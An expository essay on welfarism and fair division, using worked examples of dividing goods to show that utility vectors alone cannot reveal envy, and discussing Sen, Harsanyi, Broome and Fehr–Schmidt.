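# Envy, fairness and the information lost when outcomes are judged by utility alone

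## Allocations, utilities and welfarism

Welfarism is the view that how good an outcome is depends only on how well off each person is in it. Utilitarianism is its best-known form, and economists often assume welfarism when they rank policies by their effect on welfare. A welfarist who compares two ways of dividing an estate or a health budget asks how well each person does under each. Other facts about the division matter only if they change how well off somebody ends up. These include who had a prior claim, who needed what, how the decision was made, and whether one heir would gladly trade places with another.

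In *Utilitarianism and beyond*, the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Bernard Williams (1982) treat every moral principle as, among other things, a rule against using some kinds of information. Welfarism rules out a great deal of information, and a case small enough to write out in full helps show how much.

### A bicycle, a guitar and a radio

Ann and Bob have to divide a bicycle, a guitar and a radio. An *allocation* is a full list of who gets what, and each person's share is their *bundle*. If they throw nothing away, there are eight possible allocations. Ann and Bob each have *preferences* over bundles, meaning that given any two, each would rather have one or does not mind which. A *utility function* gives a number to every bundle for one person, with higher numbers for bundles that are better for that person or that the person prefers.

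Suppose Ann's utilities are 4 for the bicycle, 2 for the guitar and 2 for the radio, and Bob's are 3, 1 and 2. For simplicity, suppose too that a bundle is worth the total of the things in it, although a bicycle pump is worth more to someone who has the bicycle. An allocation's *utility vector* lists everyone's utility levels, here with Ann's first.

| Ann gets | Bob gets | Utility vector | Sum | Minimum | Product |
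|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bicycle | guitar, radio | (4, 3) | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| guitar, radio | bicycle | (4, 3) | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| bicycle, guitar | radio | (6, 2) | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| bicycle, radio | guitar | (6, 1) | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| guitar | bicycle, radio | (2, 5) | 7 | 2 | 10 |
| radio | bicycle, guitar | (2, 4) | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| everything | nothing | (8, 0) | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| nothing | everything | (0, 6) | 6 | 0 | 0 |

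An allocation is *Pareto efficient* if no other available allocation makes someone better off and nobody worse off. The allocation at (6, 1) fails this test because if Ann hands Bob the radio and takes the guitar, he gains a point and she loses nothing. The allocation at (2, 4) fails for a similar reason. The other six all pass, including the two in which one person gets everything, so efficiency rules out waste but gives little further guidance. A *social ordering* goes further. It is a complete and consistent ranking of outcomes from better to worse for society, so any two outcomes can be compared.

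### From allocation to vector, and from vector to number

Information can drop out at two points on the way from an allocation to a verdict, and critics of utilitarianism often run them together.

One is the replacement of the allocation by its utility vector. Between the top two rows of the table, every item changes hands, but the vector stays at (4, 3). The vector alone doesn't show which of the two divisions took place, or who now has a way to get to work. It also omits what Ann would think of Bob's bundle, so it can't establish whether the division satisfies *no-envy*, which means that nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Economics and Economic Justice* (2004) makes the same criticism of bargaining theory, which describes the options only by their utility levels. Those levels are not enough to identify the option that a market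 would reach if everyone started with equal shares.

Replacing the vector with one number also loses information. The sum is 8 for both (6, 2) and (8, 0), although Bob gets nothing in the second. The minimum is 2 for both (6, 2) and (2, 5), although Bob is worse off in the first and Ann in the second, and the better-off person's level has no effect. The product, which economists call *Nash welfare* after the mathematician John Nash, is 12 for both (4, 3) and (6, 2). The sum is higher for (6, 2) and the minimum is higher for (4, 3), so the tie in the product fits the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's description of Nash's rule as lying somewhere between the sum and the minimum.

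Sen and Williams describe both losses of information. Judging a state of affairs by utilities alone first reduces everything about its *n* inhabitants to *n* numbers. Adding those numbers then discards whose they were and how they were distributed. After that, they write, people count as individuals no more than petrol tanks do in a study of a country's petrol consumption.

The distinction matters because the two problems call for different repairs. If a rule lets Bob get nothing, a better formula for combining utilities will fix it, but no formula will fix a rule that ignores who needed the bicycle, because that information is discarded before the formula is applied.

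### What welfarism claims

In Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, welfarism is the view that one can judge the goodness of a state of affairs entirely by the goodness of the utilities in it. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, turn this into an exact condition. Let a *profile* U be a list of utility functions, one per person, and let U(x) be the utility vector that it assigns to outcome x. A method of ranking outcomes is welfarist if and only if there is one ordering R of utility vectors such that, for every profile U that the method covers and any two outcomes x and y,

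x is at least as good as y exactly when U(x) R U(y).

Two things follow. Outcomes with the same vector are equally good, so a welfarist must be indifferent between the top two rows of the table. A rule that gives the bicycle to whoever lives further from work is not welfarist, because it can separate them. The other consequence is easier to miss: the *same* ordering of vectors has to serve for every profile. If (4, 3) beats (6, 2) when the numbers come from bicycles and guitars, it also beats it when they come from hospital treatment, or from two people with quite different tastes. (A theorem of the late 1970s derives the whole condition from three simpler ones.)

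Welfarism requires replacing allocations with utility vectors, but it leaves open how to rank those vectors. The ranking need not involve adding utilities or even reducing each vector to a single number. Leximin, for example, ranks vectors directly by comparing the worst-off people in two outcomes, then the next worst-off if those tie, and so on upwards. It puts (6, 2) above (2, 5) because the minimums tie at 2 and 6 is greater than 5.

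Utilitarianism is a good deal more specific. Sen and Williams break it into three claims:

- welfarism, that utilities are the only basis for judging states of affairs;
- sum-ranking, that the way to combine utilities is to add them;
- consequentialism, that one should choose actions by the states of affairs they lead to.

One can hold some of these views without the others. A person who wants policy to do the best it can for whoever has the lowest utility accepts welfarism and consequentialism but doesn't rank outcomes by adding up utilities. A person who judges acts by their outcomes, but thinks more freedom makes an outcome better regardless of anyone's utility, is a consequentialist but not a welfarist. A person can also be a welfarist about outcomes, ranking them by utilities alone, but reject consequentialism about acts, holding that it would be wrong to take the radio from Bob even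 if the resulting outcome ranked higher.

Definitions of welfarism vary a little. *Welfarism and Utilitarianism* (Ng 1990), which defends both doctrines, uses the term for utilitarianism without sum-ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines it as the view that well-being is the only value. Someone who values equality of well-being for its own sake is still a welfarist under Sen's definition, because that equality is a feature of the utility vector, but this is debatable under the Encyclopedia's definition.

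### Equality of utilities is a welfarist concern

Sen's best-known objection to utilitarianism concerns a disabled person, A, who gets half as much utility as B from any given income. Suppose there are 100 units of income to divide, A's utility is the square root of A's income, and B's is twice the square root of B's. The sum of utilities is largest when A gets 20 and B gets 80. A then has a utility of about 4.5 and B about 17.9, whereas an equal split would have given them 7.1 and 14.1. Maximizing the sum therefore gives A less income than B, even though A already gets less utility from any given income.

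Sen points out that the example has limits. A person with low total utility need not have low *marginal* utility, the extra utility from one more unit of income. If a disadvantaged person would gain more than others from the extra unit, maximizing the sum of utilities gives it to that person, but there is no guarantee that they would gain more.

Someone moved by the example might conclude that utility is the wrong thing to look at. It doesn't follow. Maximin, the rule that ranks outcomes by the utility of the worst-off person, gives A 80 units and B 20, which leaves both at about 8.9. It uses exactly the same information as the sum and reaches the opposite division. In Sen's terms it is another special case of welfarism, and the objection so far tells only against sum-ranking. (People often attribute maximin to the philosopher John Rawls. As Sen notes, Rawls measured advantage by what he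 called social primary goods, such as liberties and income, so his own principle is not a welfarist one.)

Many rules lie between the sum and maximin. The philosopher Derek Parfit proposed giving priority to the worse off because of how badly off they are, whatever their position relative to others. In the usual formal version of this prioritarian view, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, each person's utility is passed through a function that rises ever more slowly, and the results are added. With square roots as the function, (6, 2) scores 3.86 and (8, 0) scores 2.83, so (6, 2) ranks above (8, 0), whereas the plain sum ties them. Blackorby and Bossert describe one family of such rules, the Kolm–Pollak orderings, which add up −e^(−γu) over everyone's utility u. As γ approaches zero, the ranking approaches that of the plain sum, and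 as γ grows without limit, it approaches that of maximin. The ranking of (4, 3) and (6, 2) switches in favour of (4, 3) once γ is above about 0.28.

An egalitarian who cares about the gap between people's utilities, and not just how low the lowest are, cannot use a sum of separate terms, one for each person. She can instead subtract half the gap from the total, which gives 6.5 for (4, 3) and 6 for (6, 2). This rule still depends only on the two utilities, so she remains a welfarist however much weight she gives to equality of utilities.

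### What the numbers stand for

So far "utility" has been only a label on a column of figures. Philosophers usually sort theories of what makes a life go well for the person living it into three groups. Hedonists say it is pleasure and the absence of pain. Desire theorists say it is getting what one wants. Objective-list theorists say it is having certain goods, such as friendship or knowledge, that benefit people whether or not they want them.

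Economists more often use utility to mean a numerical record of a person's preferences, which can differ from all three. Ann might prefer the allocation that gives Bob the bicycle because she is fond of him. Bob might want the guitar because he wrongly thinks he will practise. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, name altruism, poor information and irrationality as reasons not to equate preference with well-being. Their own utility numbers measure lifetime well-being, which they define broadly to include health, liberty, accomplishment and good relationships as well as enjoyment. They have reason to define it broadly, because a welfarist can value liberty only for its contribution to well-being, and a narrow definition would make welfarism much harder to believe.

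Whatever utility is, the sum and the minimum both require Ann's and Bob's numbers to be comparable in some way. Preferences alone do not make them comparable, because they fix only the order of each person's numbers, and any other numbers in the same order would represent them equally well. One can find out what more a rule needs by changing the numbers and checking whether its ranking of (4, 3) and (6, 2) changes.

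Adding 10 to all of Bob's utilities changes the vectors to (4, 13) and (6, 12). The sum still ranks the second higher, but the minimum now does too, because Ann is now the worse-off person in both. Maximin therefore requires comparisons of *levels*, of who is worse off than whom, and the sum does not. Multiplying Bob's original utilities by 5 instead gives (4, 15) and (6, 10), and the sum now ranks the first higher. The sum therefore requires comparisons of *differences*: whether the 2 points Ann gains in moving from (4, 3) to (6, 2) outweigh the 1 point Bob loses. Replacing all the original utilities, both Ann's and Bob's, with their logarithms leaves the minimum's ranking unchanged but makes the two sums equal. Sen concludes in *Rawls versus Bentham* that each rule omits something essential, since maximin leaves out differences in welfare and utilitarianism leaves out its levels.

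In the 1930s, economists such as Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks tried to avoid comparing one person's utility with another's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that left them with little besides the Pareto principle, which approves a change when it benefits everyone concerned. Most policies hurt somebody, so the principle cannot approve them. Social orderings face a similar problem. If utility numbers represent only the order of each person's own preferences, the only orderings defined by Blackorby and Bossert that can still be used are dictatorial, meaning that they copy one person's ranking and disregard everyone else's.

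Another way to make people's utilities comparable is to stipulate a scale for each person so that equal gains have equal social importance. Maximising the sum is then hard to object to, but Sen replies that this is because the principle now has very little content. Whoever chooses the scales has already made the moral judgements, and the numbers no longer describe anything about Ann or Bob that one could check.

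Nash's rule for bargaining avoids comparisons in a different way. It multiplies together the parties' gains over what they would have if the talks failed, so neither the zero point nor the unit of anyone's scale affects the result. (With Bob's figures multiplied by 5, the two products are both 60, and the tie stands.) This is convenient but has a drawback, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a prize that two parties cannot split. Nash's rule gives a fifty-fifty lottery whether the prize is a dollar for whoever wins it or a dollar for one party and ten dollars for the other.

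## Why utility levels do not reveal envy

Replacing an allocation with a utility vector loses information about whether anyone would prefer someone else's bundle. This loss is easy to miss with only two people, Ann and Bob, because a little extra information is often enough to work out whether either envies the other. That method fails with three people, and two allocations can give everyone exactly the same utility but differ in whether anyone envies anyone.

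### What no-envy requires

Let A_i be the bundle that person i gets in allocation A, and let u_i be person i's utility function. The allocation satisfies no-envy, or is *envy-free*, if

u_i(A_i) ≥ u_i(A_j) for all people i and j.

Person i envies person j if u_i(A_j) is greater than u_i(A_i). The term u_i(A_j) is a *cross-valuation*, the value that i puts on j's bundle. Both sides of the inequality use i's utility function, so no-envy never compares one person's utility with another's. *Harm Ratio*, by Ebadian, Freeman and Shah, counts this among the criterion's distinctive features.

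Several people seem to have arrived at the idea of no-envy independently. According to Thomson's *Fair Allocation Rules* (2007), the economist Jan Tinbergen devoted a few pages to it in 1953 and said he had developed it in conversation with the physicist Paul Ehrenfest. It also appears in George Gamow and Marvin Stern's book of mathematical puzzles, *Puzzle-Math* (1958), which asks how three people could share some brandy when they may disagree about which glass holds the most. Economists usually credit the idea to Duncan Foley, who brought it into economics in 1967.

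Serge-Christophe Kolm took up no-envy in the early 1970s in a book, translated into English as Kolm (1997), *Justice and equity*, that relates it to equal freedom. If everyone chooses from the same menu and nobody's choice reduces anyone else's options, nobody can prefer another person's bundle, because they could have chosen it themselves. Varian (1974), in *Equity, envy, and efficiency*, called an allocation fair if it satisfies both no-envy and Pareto efficiency. He considered this a minimal requirement, since it takes account only of people's preferences and how much there is to divide.

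Efficiency is required because people could otherwise avoid envy by wasting goods. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (Endriss, 2010) gives the example of two people who both want a single item and avoid envy by throwing it away. If one of them must get the item, the other will be envious, so people dividing indivisible goods often have to settle for something weaker than no-envy. With divisible goods, efficient envy-free allocations exist under standard assumptions.

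The word "envy" is a bit misleading here. It ordinarily refers to a feeling, and Thomson reports that some economists would reserve it for people whose preferences depend on what others consume. In the technical sense, a person envies a neighbour if they would accept a swap of bundles, even if they care only about their own bundle and bear no grudge. Resenting a neighbour's good luck without wanting what the neighbour has does not count as envy in this sense. Whether utility should include such feelings is a separate question. Thomson thinks a neutral phrase such as "robustness under permutations" might be more accurate, but keeps the common term.

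### Two allocations with the same utilities

Suppose three people have to divide five goods, g, p, q, r and s, and a bundle is again worth the sum of the values of the goods in it. The three people value the goods as follows.

| | g | p | q | r | s | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

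Allocations X and Y both give g to person 1. X gives p and r to person 2, and q and s to person 3. Y gives p and q to person 2, and r and s to person 3. Moving from X to Y only swaps r and q between persons 2 and 3. Each of them values q at 4 and r at 4, so the swap changes neither person's utility, and both allocations have the utility vector (4, 8, 8).

Person 1, however, values q at 3 and r at nothing. In X she values every bundle at 4, including her own, so she envies nobody. In Y person 2's bundle contains both p and q, which she values at 7 together, so she envies person 2. Her envy results from an exchange between two other people that left them both as well off as before and her own bundle unchanged.

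One might hope that envy goes along with some other defect, so that a good enough rule for ranking utility vectors would avoid Y anyway. But X and Y tie for best under all the main candidates:

- The sum is 20 in both. Nobody values any of the five goods at more than 4, so no allocation can do better.
- The product is 256 in both. Person 1 may as well have g, since nobody else wants it. If she gets nothing more, the others can reach at most 8 each, which gives 4 × 8 × 8 = 256. If she also gets p, her utility rises to 8 but the others can manage only 4 and 8, which gives 256 again. Every other bundle for her leads to a lower product.
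- The minimum is 4 in both. To raise it, persons 2 and 3 would each need at least 8, because their utilities come in multiples of 4. That takes p, q, r and s, and leaves person 1 with g, which is worth 4 to her. Leximin can't improve on 4, 8, 8 either, given that the sum can't exceed 20.

So someone who maximises the sum, the product or the minimum of utilities can end up at Y and has no reason to move to X. The same is true of any welfarist rule, since X and Y have the same utility vector. One could use no-envy to break the tie, but then the rule would no longer be welfarist.

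### The information outside the diagonal

The difference becomes visible if one writes down what each person thinks of every bundle. In X the values are:

| | Bundle of person 1 (g) | Bundle of person 2 (p, r) | Bundle of person 3 (q, s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | **4** | 4 | 4 |
| Person 2 | 0 | **8** | 4 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 4 | **8** |

In Y they are:

| | Bundle of person 1 (g) | Bundle of person 2 (p, q) | Bundle of person 3 (r, s) |
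|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Person 2 | 0 | **8** | 4 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 4 | **8** |

The utility vector is the diagonal, shown in bold, and the other entries are the cross-valuations. A person envies someone else if their row contains a number larger than the bold one. The vector includes only three of the nine numbers when there are three people, and a hundred of the ten thousand when there are a hundred people.

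The missing numbers are themselves facts about utility. The 7 in the second table is the utility person 1 would have if she and person 2 swapped bundles. But the swap is a third allocation, and a welfarist who compares X with Y may look only at the utility vectors of X and Y. In *The Informational Basis of the Theory of Fair Allocation*, Fleurbaey, Suzumura and Tadenuma (2002) argue that research on fair division owes much of its success to using this kind of wider information about preferences. They also quote Sen, who credited that research with bringing into social judgments comparisons between people's positions within a single state of affairs.

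No-envy needs information that the vector lacks, but it depends only on the order of each person's values, not their size. Multiplying all of person 1's values by 10 changes the vector of both allocations to (40, 8, 8). Maximizing the sum now means giving her everything except r, although nobody's preferences have changed. Who envies whom stays the same. In Y, person 1's row is now 40, 70 and 10, so she still envies person 2 and still doesn't envy person 3. Any other change that keeps her values in the same order would also leave her envy as it was. Endriss considers it an attraction of no-envy that it can be defined from ordinal preferences alone.

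Measures of *how much* people envy can lose this advantage. One measure Endriss lists is the gap between the value a person places on the envied bundle and the value they place on their own. For person 1 in Y, the gap is 3 points on the original scale and 30 after the multiplication. Counting the people who envy somebody keeps the advantage, since the count is one on both scales.

### Equal utility and proportional shares

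If person 1's values double instead, X and Y both have the utility vector (8, 8, 8). An egalitarian who looks only at utility levels can't fault Y, but in Y person 1 values her own bundle at 8 and person 2's at 14. So people can have equal utility and still envy each other. They can also have unequal utility without envy, since on the original scale X gives person 1 half as much utility as each of the others and she envies neither of them.

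When everyone has the same utility function, one person envies another exactly when her utility level is lower. If Ann and Bob value every bundle identically and Ann's level is lower, she must value Bob's bundle more than her own. This may be why people are tempted to infer envy from utility levels, but the inference requires knowing that the utility functions are the same, which can't be determined from the levels alone.

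Proportionality is more closely related to envy-freeness. Hugo Steinhaus studied it in the 1940s as a standard for dividing a cake. It requires each of n people to get at least 1/n of the value they place on the whole, which in the three-person example means at least 4 out of 12. Both X and Y are proportional, with person 1 getting exactly a third in each, so proportionality does not rule out the envy in Y.

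With additive values, envy-freeness does imply proportionality. Hsu (2025) proves this in two steps in *Fair Division of Indivisible Items*. If a person values their own bundle at least as highly as each of the n bundles, then n times the value of their bundle is at least the total value of all the items. Dividing by n shows that their bundle is worth at least 1/n of the total to them, which is what proportionality requires.

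Hsu also describes an allocation that is proportional but not envy-free. Three people sit in a circle with one item each. Each person values their own item at 1, the next person's at 2 and the remaining one at 0. Everyone has a third of their total, utilities are equal at (1, 1, 1), and everyone envies somebody. A welfarist can easily reply that any sensible rule would already have rejected this allocation, because moving the items one place round the circle gives everyone 2. Thomson describes a more general result, due to Varian and to Allan Feldman and Alan Kirman. When people are free to swap bundles, every efficient allocation has at least one person who envies nobody, because otherwise the envy would contain a circle and the people in it could all gain by trading. Efficiency therefore removes circles of envy, but not the envy in Y, which runs only one way because person 2 would lose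 everything in a swap.

Ebadian and colleagues say that one can't check no-envy from the utility vector, and they propose a stricter criterion that needs only the utility vectors of the available outcomes. They want it for decisions such as elections, where everyone shares one outcome and nobody has a bundle to envy. They start from the fact that if i envies j and values are additive, giving i both bundles would more than double i's utility and hurt only j. At its basic level, with what they call an individual harm ratio of 1, the criterion accepts an outcome only if no alternative would more than double one person's utility while making at most one other person worse off. When people divide goods with additive values, every allocation that passes is therefore envy-free.

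Y fails this test. Giving g, p and q to person 1 would raise her utility from 4 to 11 and leave person 3 at 8, so only person 2 would be worse off. The same alternative is available from X, so X fails too, although nobody in X envies anybody. Ebadian and colleagues intend the criterion to be stronger than no-envy, so this isn't a flaw in it. But any test that uses only utility vectors must treat X and Y the same, so it can't reject Y for its envy without also rejecting X.

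### When two people are enough

Let T_i be the value that person i puts on all the goods together. If there are two people with additive values and they hand out every good, then the other person's bundle is worth T_i − u_i(A_i) to person i. So i envies exactly when

u_i(A_i) < T_i / 2,

that is, when i holds less than half of their own total. Ann's total for the bicycle, the guitar and the radio is 8, and Bob's is 6. The envy-free allocations are therefore the ones that give Ann at least 4 and Bob at least 3, which are the two at (4, 3). In this setting, as Endriss notes, no-envy and proportionality are the same property.

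The calculation needs the totals as well as the levels. Suppose Bob valued the bicycle at 5 instead of 3. If Ann had the bicycle and Bob the guitar and radio, the vector would still be (4, 3), but Bob's total would now be 8 and he would envy Ann. Researchers often avoid needing separate totals by scaling utilities so that each person's total is 1, as Endriss does for cake-cutting. For Ann and Bob, a level below one half would then mean envy.

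With a third person, subtraction gives only the combined value of the other two bundles. For person 1 this is 8 in both X and Y, but it splits into 4 and 4 in X and into 7 and 1 in Y. Utility levels are still enough to determine envy in some cases. If there are n people and nobody puts a negative value on anything, a person with less than 1/n of their total must envy somebody, because the other bundles are on average worth more than 1/n of the total to them. A person with at least half of their total can't envy anybody, because all the other bundles together are worth no more to them than their own. Persons 2 and 3 have 8 out of 12 each, so they envy nobody. Person 1 has exactly a third, and from 1/n up to one half the levels don't determine whether a person envies anybody. That range is empty for two people and runs from 1 per cent to 50 per cent for a hundred.

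The half-of-total test also fails for two people if they leave something undistributed. When Endriss's two people throw away the item they both want, each has less than half of their total, but neither envies the other.

It also fails when values are not additive. Suppose Ann and Bob divide ten loaves and ten cheeses between them. Ann's utility is the number of her loaves multiplied by the number of her cheeses, while Bob's is twice his loaves plus his cheeses. If Ann gets four of each and Bob gets six of each, their utilities are 16 and 18, and Ann envies Bob because she values his bundle at 36. If Ann instead gets two loaves and eight cheeses and Bob gets the rest, their utilities are unchanged, but she values his bundle at 16 and doesn't envy him. Thomson draws a similar two-person case in which both allocations are efficient and only one is envy-free. Choosing the allocations that are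 both efficient and envy-free therefore violates Pareto indifference, the condition that two outcomes are equally good if everyone is equally well off in both. According to Thomson, virtually all the other commonly discussed ways of choosing an allocation satisfy Pareto indifference.

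## Can feelings, chances and rights be counted inside utility?

A welfarist can reply to the example of X and Y that if person 1 minds that person 2 ended up with both p and q, her utility in Y is less than 4. Once the numbers include how much she minds, the two allocations have different utility vectors, so a welfarist can prefer X.

*What is the general Welfare* (Manski, 2025) defends a general version of this reply. Manski is puzzled by Sen's 1977 claim that welfarism is a very restrictive approach to social decisions, because the economic concept of utility does not limit what a person may care about. A utility function can rank whole states of society and give weight to justice, equality or the interests of future generations. If so, a rule that uses only utilities can respond to everything that anybody values. The reply is most convincing when the unfairness consists of somebody feeling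 bad about their share.

### Putting a dislike of inequality into the numbers

The best-known utility function of this kind comes from the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). It applies to amounts of money. For two players, if x_i is player i's own payoff and x_j is the other's, then

U_i = x_i − α_i max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β_i max(x_i − x_j, 0).

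α_i is how much player i dislikes having less than the other player, and β_i is how much i dislikes having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β_i is no greater than α_i, since people usually mind being behind more than being ahead, and that β_i is at least 0 and less than 1. A richer player with β = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the poorer one. With β = 1, the richer player would be willing to throw the dollar away to reduce the gap, which Fehr and Schmidt find very implausible. They put no upper limit on α.

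If the payoffs are 4 and 8, the poorer player's utility is 4 − 4α and the richer player's is 8 − 4β. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25 for both players, their utilities are 2 and 7, a total of 9. Payoffs of 5 each give a total utility of 10, so maximizing the sum of utilities now favours an equal division of less money. If the poorer player's α is above 1, their utility is negative and they would rather both players got nothing. The model can therefore explain why people turn down low offers in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a division of some money and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing.

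To adapt the function to bundles, one can replace the other player's payoff with i's cross-valuation of the other person's bundle. With several people, Fehr and Schmidt average the comparisons. In Y, person 1 values the other two bundles at 7 and 1, and her own at 4. If we set β at 0 for simplicity, her utility is 4 − 1.5α in Y and still 4 in X. So the reply works if α is above 0. If α is 0, the utility vectors of X and Y are the same again, even though person 1 still prefers person 2's bundle to her own.

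### Which feelings should count?

Suppose Ann has 8, Bob has 4, and Ann could get 2 more without anyone losing money. Bob's utility would fall by 2α. If his α is above 1 and Ann doesn't mind being ahead, the sum of utilities falls, and a utilitarian who counts Bob's feelings has to turn the money down. Many people would think Bob's envy shouldn't count for this much.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on envy quotes Kant, who thought envy aims, at least in a person's wishes, at destroying other people's good fortune. It also quotes Adam Smith, who thought envy is a dislike of the superiority of people who are entitled to it. If Smith is right, a person can envy someone whose larger share is fair, so the feeling is poor evidence of unfairness. Kolm (1995), in *The Economics of Social Sentiments*, treated the feeling separately from the no-envy criterion.

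Some people also act on such feelings. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes games in which players can accept a loss to make others worse off. If a utilitarian counts all preferences, including malicious ones, the malice of enough people could justify hurting somebody.

The economist John Harsanyi, himself a utilitarian, excluded such preferences. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), reprinted in the volume edited by Sen and Williams, he argued that utilitarianism rests on general goodwill between people, so it can't require anyone to help satisfy another person's sadism, envy, resentment or malice. The malicious person is still a member of the moral community, and their other interests count in full. Ng would also exclude from social evaluation any concern for others, kind or malicious, that makes no difference to the welfare of the person who has it.

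This seems reasonable, but it undermines the welfarist's reply. Person 1's unhappiness in Y could be envy, which Harsanyi would exclude, or a justified complaint about an unfair division, which the welfarist needs to count. The strength of the feeling doesn't show which it is, so one has to look at the bundles and judge whether the division was fair, a judgment the utility numbers were supposed to provide.

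Harsanyi would exclude choices that people make rashly or in strong excitement. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, objects that this makes Harsanyi's theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to liberty. The objection is weaker against excluding malice, because that protects the people the malice is aimed at, while excluding rash choices overrides the person who made them.

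The feelings can also be missing, because people who have never had much may stop wanting more. *Sour Grapes*, an essay by the philosopher Jon Elster in the same volume, takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Suppose Bob has 4 and Ann 8, with β at 0 for both. If Bob's α is 1, their utilities are 0 and 8, a total of 8. Dividing the money equally would raise the total to 12. Persuading Bob not to mind the gap would also raise it to 12, since his utility would then be 4 and Ann's still 8. The sum of utilities therefore gives no reason to prefer dividing the money equally.

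A welfarist can answer that utility should measure what Bob would want if he were better informed. Harsanyi separates informed preferences from actual ones for this kind of reason in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*. This helps if Bob doesn't know what he is missing, but not if he knows and has given up.

### A coin toss and a direct gift

Suppose Ann and Bob have equal claims to a good they can't share, and it is worth 1 to whoever gets it. We could give it to Ann, or toss a coin. The economist Peter Diamond used an example like this in 1967 to argue that the toss is better, because it gives Bob a chance.

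The gift leads to the utility vector (1, 0), and the toss leads to either (1, 0) or (0, 1). These two vectors differ only in who has the good, so an impartial rule ranks them equally. According to the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, a lottery between two equally good results is as good as either of them, so the toss is no better than the gift. Diamond accepted this theory for an individual's own choices but not for choices on behalf of a society.

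Harsanyi replied in a 1975 paper that welfare economists have no special exemption from the rules of rational choice. In his argument for utilitarianism, as Manski describes it, people choose principles without knowing their position in society and assign an equal probability to every position. Someone equally likely to be Ann or Bob has a half chance of the good under either the gift or the toss, and so would be indifferent between them. But Bob already knows that he is Bob, and under the gift his chance is zero.

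Another option is to apply a welfarist rule to people's *expected* utilities, which are their utilities averaged by probability. The gift then gives (1, 0) and the toss (½, ½), so maximin ranks the toss higher. But if Ann wins, the choice is again between letting her have the good, at (1, 0), and tossing once more, at (½, ½). Maximin would rank another toss higher every time. Stopping requires taking into account that Bob has already had his chance, which the utilities of the remaining options don't show.

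Manski distinguishes equal treatment before uncertainty resolves from equal treatment afterwards, and governments use both. Jury service and random tax audits give people equal chances of unequal treatment, as the Vietnam draft lottery did. Income tax treats people equally afterwards. Two Americans with the same income, deductions and exemptions owe the same amount, and nobody proposes giving them equal chances of a high bill instead.

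The philosopher John Broome proposed a way to agree with Diamond about the coin without giving up the standard theory. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), he treats unfairness as a harm to the person who suffers it, and so as part of the outcome. If Bob loses a toss, he lacks the good, but if somebody gives it to Ann directly, he has also been treated unfairly. Suppose this harm lowers Bob's utility by 0.3. Giving the good to Ann directly then leads to (1, −0.3), which sums to 0.7, while the toss leads to a sum of 1 whichever way it lands. Unlike a reply based on feelings, this works even if Bob never finds out about the unfair treatment.

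The worry is that one could rescue any theory this way. Broome describes Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, staying home to visiting Rome, and mountaineering to staying home. These preferences go in a circle. But Maurice can say that staying home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, so it's a different outcome from staying home when the alternative is Rome. If such distinctions are always available, no pattern of choices can break the rules of rationality.

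Broome answers that two outcomes should count as different only if the difference would justify preferring one to the other. This restores some content, but it requires a judgment about which differences matter. In Diamond's example, one must believe that denying Bob a chance is unfair before subtracting 0.3, so the utility numbers reflect a view about fairness that came from elsewhere.

### Coercion and the liberal paradox

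Sen's examples about coercion test the reply differently, because in them the utilities match after everything has been counted. *Personal Utilities and Public Judgements* (1979) compares two ways of changing a situation in which one person is hungry and another has plenty, with utilities of 4 and 10. In the first, some food is moved to the hungry person, and the utilities become 7 and 8. In the second, the food stays where it is, but the hungry person, who is a sadist, tortures the other, and the utilities again become 7 and 8. Anyone who ranks outcomes by utilities alone and approves of the first change must approve of the second.

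Harsanyi can avoid this conclusion by excluding the pleasure of torture. The second change then leads to 4 and 8, which is better for nobody. But he has to know where the pleasure came from, and the number 7 doesn't contain that information. Excluding such pleasures also doesn't help when the coercion involves no malice. Suppose one family sells its house to make room for a road. Another refuses to sell, so the council evicts it and pays enough compensation to leave it exactly as well off as the first. A welfarist can prefer the sale only by finding some further loss of utility in the eviction, and by assumption there is none.

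Sen's *liberal paradox*, from *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), needs only people's preferences, not utility numbers. In his example, two people, Prude and Lewd, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* between them. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, since it might do him good, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

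Suppose that each man has the right to decide whether he himself reads the book if the other does not. Then:

- nobody reading is better than Prude reading, because Prude prefers it and it concerns only his own reading;
- Lewd reading is better than nobody reading, for the corresponding reason;
- Prude reading is better than Lewd reading, because both men prefer it.

The ranking is circular, so no outcome is best. If we take preferences as the measure of who is better off, even this small amount of liberty conflicts with weak Pareto, the condition that an outcome is better if everyone is strictly better off in it.

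The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that rights limit which outcomes are open to choice, rather than ranking them. On this view, each man decides for himself whether to read. Prude declines and Lewd reads, so there is no circle. But both men would still prefer Prude to be the reader, so respecting their rights leads to an outcome that they both rank below another one.

The conflict arises because each man cares about what the other reads. If we count only their preferences about their own reading, Prude prefers not to read and Lewd prefers to read, so both do best when Lewd reads. Sen's example is therefore awkward for Manski's proposal, because the preferences Manski wants to include are the ones that produce the paradox.

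### Equal voice

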